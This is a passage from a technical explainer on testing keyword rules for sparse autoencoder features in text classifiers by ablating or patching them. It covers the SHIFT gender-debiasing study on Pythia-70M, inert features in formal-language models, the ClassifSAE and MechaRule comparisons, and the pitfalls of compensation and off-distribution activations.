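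The estimate can be poor when the classifier's output doesn't change linearly with the feature's activation. If a classifier returns 0.99, a small change to the feature may barely affect the output, but removing the feature may change it a lot. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the ablated activation and the real one. For a shortlist of features, the analyst can run the ablations instead.

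### What to put in the feature's place

Setting the activation to zero is one case of a more general change, which replaces $z_i$ with some other value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\, d_i$$

Suppose the analyst compares "call me asap" with "call me today". The activations below are invented.

| Replacement | Value of $c$ | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | the effect of the feature being active at all |
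| Mean over all tokens | 0.02 | the effect of its departure from the average |
| Value from the edited text | 1.5 | the effect of this particular edit on the feature |

Setting a sparse feature to zero is nearly the same as setting it to its mean, because the feature is inactive on almost every token. The choice matters more for an ordinary neuron, which may be far from zero on every text. Setting such a neuron to zero can disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the text, so many experiments use the mean instead.

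Copying a value from another run is called patching. In this example, the feature still responds a little to "today", so zeroing it would overstate the effect of the edit. Patching gives the right value, but it requires matching the tokens in the two runs. This is easy if the replacement has as many tokens as the original and hard if the analyst deletes a word or rewrites the sentence. Le Bail and colleagues avoid this problem by reading one summary vector per text.

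### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used ablation to repair a classifier with a known shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

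Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature in the model affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep those with large effects. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect the texts and tokens that activate each feature most, along with the tokens whose probability changes most when it is ablated. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women.
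3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
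| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

(The last two columns are averages, which follow from the published accuracies for profession and gender when the four groups are equal in size.)

The original classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people it had seen in training, but misclassified about three quarters of the others. Ablation removed most of that gap but lowered accuracy on the familiar groups by about seven points. Retraining halved the remaining gap, even though the training data were as biased as before.

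SHIFT needs only a person who can recognise a feature about gender, not examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues also used the labels of the balanced data to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and accuracy was again 88.5%. The published worst-group accuracy for that version, 62.9%, is inconsistent with its other figures, because together they would require another group's accuracy to be above 100%. Choosing 55 neurons in the same way gave an overall accuracy of only 75.5%. People could not interpret the neurons at all, so the researchers dropped the plan to select neurons by hand.

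### When the features are lists of words

A later reanalysis, posted on a research forum, tested how much of this result depends on anything more complicated than gendered words. Ten of the 55 features came from an autoencoder on the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet combined it with information from neighbouring tokens. The researchers ablated these ten alone, then the other 45 alone. They also deleted pronouns and titles such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on what remained, without using an autoencoder.

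| Change | Accuracy | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, new classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, new classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

An embedding feature responds only to which token is present, because a token's vector is the same in every sentence. A keyword rule can therefore fit the feature perfectly by listing the tokens that make it fire. Ablating the feature removes only one component of the vector for "she", whereas deletion removes the whole word. Here, ablating ten embedding features had most of the effect of ablating all 55 features.

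The task itself needs little more than word counts. The classifier averages the vectors of all the tokens in a biography before applying its weights $w$. If it reads the embedding layer, where the vectors are $e_1, \dots, e_T$, its score is

$$w^\top \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top e_t$$

so every token has one fixed weight, as in Verma's fake news classifier. With the embeddings of a different model, such a classifier reached 92.7% after the researchers deleted the gendered words from the biased training data.

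When a feature responds only to a list of words, an analyst who has its keyword rule can often edit those words in the text instead of changing the feature, which takes less work and is easier to explain. The autoencoder may still have helped find the list. Results on Bias in Bios can't show this, because anyone asked to remove gender would think of "she" and "his" without an autoencoder.

The 93.7% should be compared with SHIFT's 93.1% after retraining, because the 88.5% comes from the original classifier with features removed, while the 93.7% comes from a newly trained one. By that comparison, the two methods are about equal. However, deletion did that well only when the new classifier read layer 1. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, it reached 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. Biographies contain other signs of gender, such as first names and phrases like "mother of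 two", and the classifier on layer 4 may have picked these up.

The ablations test whether the original classifier relied on the words, since they leave its weights unchanged. Deleting the words before training, as in Verma's removal of "Reuters", doesn't test this because it trains a new classifier.

The reanalysis argues that the dataset is too simple to show whether SHIFT works. It doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it mentions promising results from later studies on harder data. A more informative test would use a shortcut that no short list of words captures.

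### Features that do nothing

Changing a feature can have no effect even when the feature closely matches a concept. Menon, Krueger and colleagues found examples in small language models trained on artificial languages (*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, 2024). The grammars are fully known, so the researchers could check exactly what each feature tracked.

One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, as in "plus 3 4". To write a valid one, the model has to track how many more expressions are needed. Menon and colleagues found a feature that is active when exactly one more is needed. They gave the model four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and held the feature at zero, at its largest value or at minus that value. The model still produced exactly the number needed in every case.

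Another language is a small fragment of English in which only a noun can follow an adjective. One feature is active only on adjectives, so a rule that lists the adjectives should describe it well. Holding the feature at various values barely changed the proportions of nouns, verbs and other words in the model's output.

Despite these results, the models may still use the count and the adjectives, because an inert feature shows only that the model can do without that feature. Menon and colleagues passed on only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so no information could travel through the error term. If the model still counted correctly with its counting feature fixed, the information must have come from other features, or the next layer must have recomputed the count from them.

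They then trained new autoencoders with an extra term in the loss. This term mixes the features of two tokens and penalises the autoencoder if the model's output is not the corresponding mix of the two outputs. The adjective feature from this training did push the model towards nouns, as expected, but the sentences became much less grammatical as soon as the mix of words shifted noticeably. The method also found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where the kind of word that comes next doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

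The models were tiny, with two layers, and generated text instead of classifying it, so the experiment doesn't show how common inert features are in a classifier. It does show that an analyst still needs to run the ablation even when the rule fits.

### How often one feature changes the label

The best comparison on real classifiers comes from Le Bail and colleagues (EACL, March 2026). Their method, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a small second classifier, which has to reproduce the original classifier's predictions from only some of the features. This pushes information that matters for the label into those features. A penalty also discourages any feature from firing on more than about a tenth of the texts.

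They compared ClassifSAE with a standard autoencoder and three other ways of finding meaningful directions in activations. ICA looks for directions that are statistically independent. ConceptSHAP looks for a set of directions from which the classifier's predictions can be recovered. HI-Concept is similar but also rewards directions for having a large effect on the output. Each method supplied 20 features per classifier. The figures are the percentage of texts on which ablating one active feature changed the predicted label, averaged over features and four datasets:

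| Method | BERT | GPT-J | Mistral | Llama | Average of seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HI-Concept | 29.7 | 26.2 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| Standard autoencoder | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| ICA | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

HI-Concept scores best overall, as expected, since its training objective is close to this score. But the ranking varies by model. On Llama, ClassifSAE comes first and HI-Concept third, and on Mistral the standard autoencoder scores slightly higher than ClassifSAE.

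These figures count only texts on which the feature is active, because averaging over all texts would understate the effect of rare features. For example, if a feature fires on 1% of texts and changes the label on half of those, it changes the label on only 0.5% of all texts.

The features with the largest effects may also be the hardest to describe with keywords, because a short list of words is unlikely to fit a feature active on half of all texts. HI-Concept's features were active on 39% to 62% of texts, depending on the model, while ClassifSAE's were active on 8% to 10%. Texts that share a ClassifSAE feature were also more alike in meaning, as judged by a separate language model.

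Le Bail and colleagues took the features from the last or second-last layer, where the classifier has already combined much of the evidence in the text. Changing a feature there may have a large effect on the decision because the feature represents something close to the label, but this doesn't show much about which words led to the decision.

### Ablating where the rule matches and where it doesn't

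An ablation can also test the rule. If the rule describes when a part of the model matters, removing that part should change more outputs on texts that match the rule than on texts that don't. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, built the MechaRule pipeline around this comparison. MechaRule ablates units (single entries of the vectors that the model's layers output) rather than autoencoder features, but its definitions also apply to features.

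They take only texts with the same outcome before ablation, such as all the sums the model gets right, and split them by whether the rule matches. Let $\delta_+$ be the share of matching texts whose outcome changes after the ablation, and $\delta_-$ the share of the others. Then

$$\text{strength} = \max(\delta_+, \delta_-), \qquad \text{selectivity} = \delta_+ - \delta_-$$

Ablating a unit can have a large effect whether or not the rule matches. In Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating one early unit spoiled 97% of correct answers to arithmetic problems where the rule matched and 100% where it didn't, so the unit was essential to these answers in both cases. Ablating another unit had more effect where the rule didn't match, spoiling 46% of correct answers there and 10% where it did. Ablating a third corrected 29% of wrong answers where the rule matched and 7% elsewhere, so in this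 case the rule did identify where ablation had more effect.

For each unit that passed a strength test, the pipeline generated a new rule to predict which problems the ablation would affect. The rules use conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". On Qwen2-7B, the pipeline found 135 units for arithmetic, and for 114 of them the new rule predicted the changes well on held-out problems (a correlation of at least 0.70). On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, it found 40 units, and only 12 had a rule that reached this correlation.

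Sovrano and colleagues report that these units account for 100% of the correct answers on each model, meaning that for every correct answer, ablating at least one of the units alone makes the answer wrong. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a single unit whose ablation ruins nearly every correct answer is almost enough to reach 100%. GPT-J, an older model, could solve only 2% of the problems, so its 100% covers only those.

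They also ran the pipeline on HANS, the test set with misleading word overlap. Qwen2-7B was right on 61.5% of 1,024 examples, not far above chance. The pipeline found 29 units with rules, and 23 of the rules also held on new examples. In arithmetic, ablating units only while the model generated its answer had been enough. On HANS, this yielded no reliable units, so the researchers also had to ablate them while the model processed the sentences. This fits the idea that the model handles overlap while processing the input, which is also when a text classifier does all its computation.

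For an autoencoder feature, selectivity is partly automatic, because subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. The urgency feature fires on 104 of the 130 messages that match the support rule and on 16 of the 870 others, so ablating it can change the output on at most 16 of those 870, however the classifier works. A rule that fits the feature will therefore look selective as soon as the ablation has any effect. The size of the effect on matching messages is more informative. So is a comparison of the effects on the 104 messages and the 16, since the feature is active on both. If the effects are equal, the classifier uses the feature in the same way whether or not the keywords are there.

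### Editing the text while holding the feature still

An edit shows what the words do, and an ablation shows what the feature does. Combining them shows how much of the words' effect passes through the feature. The test needs three runs for each message:

1. Run the classifier on the original message, and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Run it on the edited message.
3. Run it on the edited message again, but set the feature back to the recorded values at the cut.

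In the paired test on 100 support messages, removing the keywords lowered the probability of "urgent" by 6 points on average. Suppose we remove the keywords but hold the feature at its original value, and the probability falls by only 4 points. Then the change in the feature accounts for about 2 points of the original drop, and other changes inside the model account for the remaining 4.

For each message, the analyst subtracts the probability in the second run from the probability in the third. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their mean is 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point mean is roughly 0 to 4 points. Reporting that "a third of the effect" passes through the feature would be misleading, because the data are compatible with anything from almost none to two thirds.

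The control edits from the earlier test reworded the messages but kept the keywords, and the probability still fell by 4 points. This equals the drop outside the feature, but the match alone doesn't show that rewording explains those 4 points and the keywords explain the 2 points inside the feature. To check, the analyst repeats the third run on the control edits. If holding the feature makes no difference there, the 2 points come from the keywords.

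She should also confirm that the edit changes the feature's activation. Some rewrites express haste in other words, and the feature may stay active on them. Holding it at its old value then changes very little, so she can't tell from the test whether the classifier uses it.

### Why the shares need not add up

The analyst can also run the test the other way round, keeping the original text and copying in the feature's value from the edited one. With invented averages, the four combinations might look like this:

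| Text | Feature's value from | Probability of "urgent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | original | 0.62 |
| Original | edited | 0.61 |
| Edited | original | 0.58 |
| Edited | edited | 0.56 |

Changing the feature makes a 2-point difference in the edited messages and a 1-point difference in the original ones. Both figures are correct, because the feature's effect depends on what else is in the activation. In the original messages, other features may already carry the same evidence.

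Suppose an edit switches off two features, A and B, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60. This could happen whether the classifier needs both features to return 0.90 or only one of them.

| | Either one is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edited text | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edited text, A held at its old value | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Original text, A switched off | 0.90 | 0.60 |

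If either feature is enough, keeping A fixed prevents the whole 30-point fall, so A seems to account for all 30 points. The same is true of B, so the two effects add up to 60 points, twice the actual fall. Yet switching off A in the original text does nothing. If both features are needed, the results are reversed. An analyst who runs only one version of the test can therefore miss a feature that matters or overstate its effect.

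In real measurements, too, ablating features together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the profession classifier, ablating the ten embedding features raised accuracy by about 24 points and ablating the other 45 features raised it by 22, but ablating all 55 raised it by only 27. Many of the later features probably respond to the same gendered words, so removing either group blocks much of the same information. In the arithmetic experiment on Qwen2-7B, ablating one unit spoiled 46% of the correct answers where the rule didn't match, and ablating another spoiled 57%. Ablating both together with 858 other units spoiled 61%.

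### When other features compensate

A small effect may prove little, because the rest of the network can make up for the missing feature. Another feature may already carry the same information, as in the classifier that needs only A or B. Or a later layer may adjust, for example by giving more weight to the word "down" when the signal from "asap" is gone.

The objection is sound, so a null result from ablating one feature should never count as proof that the classifier ignores the words. A stronger test is to find other features that fire on the same messages, ablate them together with the urgency feature, and compare the fall in the classifier's score with the sum of the falls from ablating each feature alone. If the combined fall is much larger, the features were compensating for one another. Holding the urgency feature at its original value in the edited text also helps, because the other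 features that respond to the keywords no longer receive them as input.

If deleting "asap" lowers the probability, the classifier relies on that word, whichever features carry the signal. Compensation inside the network doesn't change this conclusion.

### Activations the model would never produce

An ablated activation may be unlike any the network processed in training. If we subtract the urgency feature from the activation at the token "asap", the activation still encodes the word "asap" but no longer encodes the urgency that always came with it. The output may then change because this combination is unfamiliar rather than because the feature is missing.

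Changing one feature can also affect others, because many networks rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to the next layer. Suppose an activation of length 10 is the sum of the feature's contribution, of length 6, and a remainder of length 8 at right angles to it. Removing the feature leaves only the remainder, and rescaling then makes each of its components 25% larger than it would be with the feature present.

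Holding a feature active can be unnatural too. The news classifier's autoencoder allows eight active features per token, so restoring one that the edit switched off would usually leave a token with nine.

Sovrano and colleagues tested how much the replacement value matters when Qwen2-7B does arithmetic. They found 135 units with rules when they replaced a unit's value with its average for that position in the answer, and 50 when they used the value closest to the unit's overall average among those the model had actually produced. Part of the longer list may therefore depend on the choice of replacement.

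Copying a value from a real edited message is safer than inventing one, though it can still produce an unusual combination. A control ablation also helps, because a general disturbance would affect the control too. Liu and Deng tested features whose directions point towards particular output words. They paired each feature they removed with a control feature of matched size that was active on the same token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the tested feature changed the score of its word more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the tested features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

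That is strong evidence that the effect is specific, but it comes from the texts on which each feature was most active, so typical effects will be smaller. For the support classifier, the control would be a feature that is active on the same token with a similar strength but has no apparent link to urgency.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

Finally, the classifier may use something that no feature represents. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so it can leave out a direction that contributes little to their size but a lot to the decision. Ablating every feature would not reveal such a direction.

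The upper part receives only the activation at the cut, so the 4 points that didn't pass through the urgency feature must pass through other features or through the error. Because the error term was kept, the analyst can test this by running the edited messages again with all the features held at their old values and only the error allowed to change. If the probability still falls by 3 points, the autoencoder has missed much of what the classifier uses, and a keyword rule for any of its features can explain only part of the decision. If it falls by 0.2 points, the missing effect is in other features, which are worth searching for.

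Marks and colleagues treat the error this way when they map which parts of a model contribute to its output. In their study of how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with subjects, removing the errors from the main activations between layers severely disrupted the model. The errors therefore contained information the model used, although nobody could say what it represented.

### The missing experiment

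None of the studies described so far combines all three steps on one classifier: writing a keyword rule for a feature, editing texts, and ablating the feature. Marks and colleagues ablated a classifier's features, but a person judged those features by reading examples, without writing rules. Le Bail and colleagues ablated features without writing rules or editing texts, and they acknowledge that methods linking a feature to both the input sentence and the output are "still sparse". Sovrano and colleagues combined rules with ablations, but for ordinary units of text-generating models. Ravuru and Srivastava combined rules with text edits for classifiers but did not use sparse autoencoder features.

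The news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues would be a reasonable place to try this because it has few labels and its autoencoder already exists. An experimenter could write rules for the features with the largest estimated effects, test their fit on new articles, and run the edits with and without each feature held at its pre-edit value.
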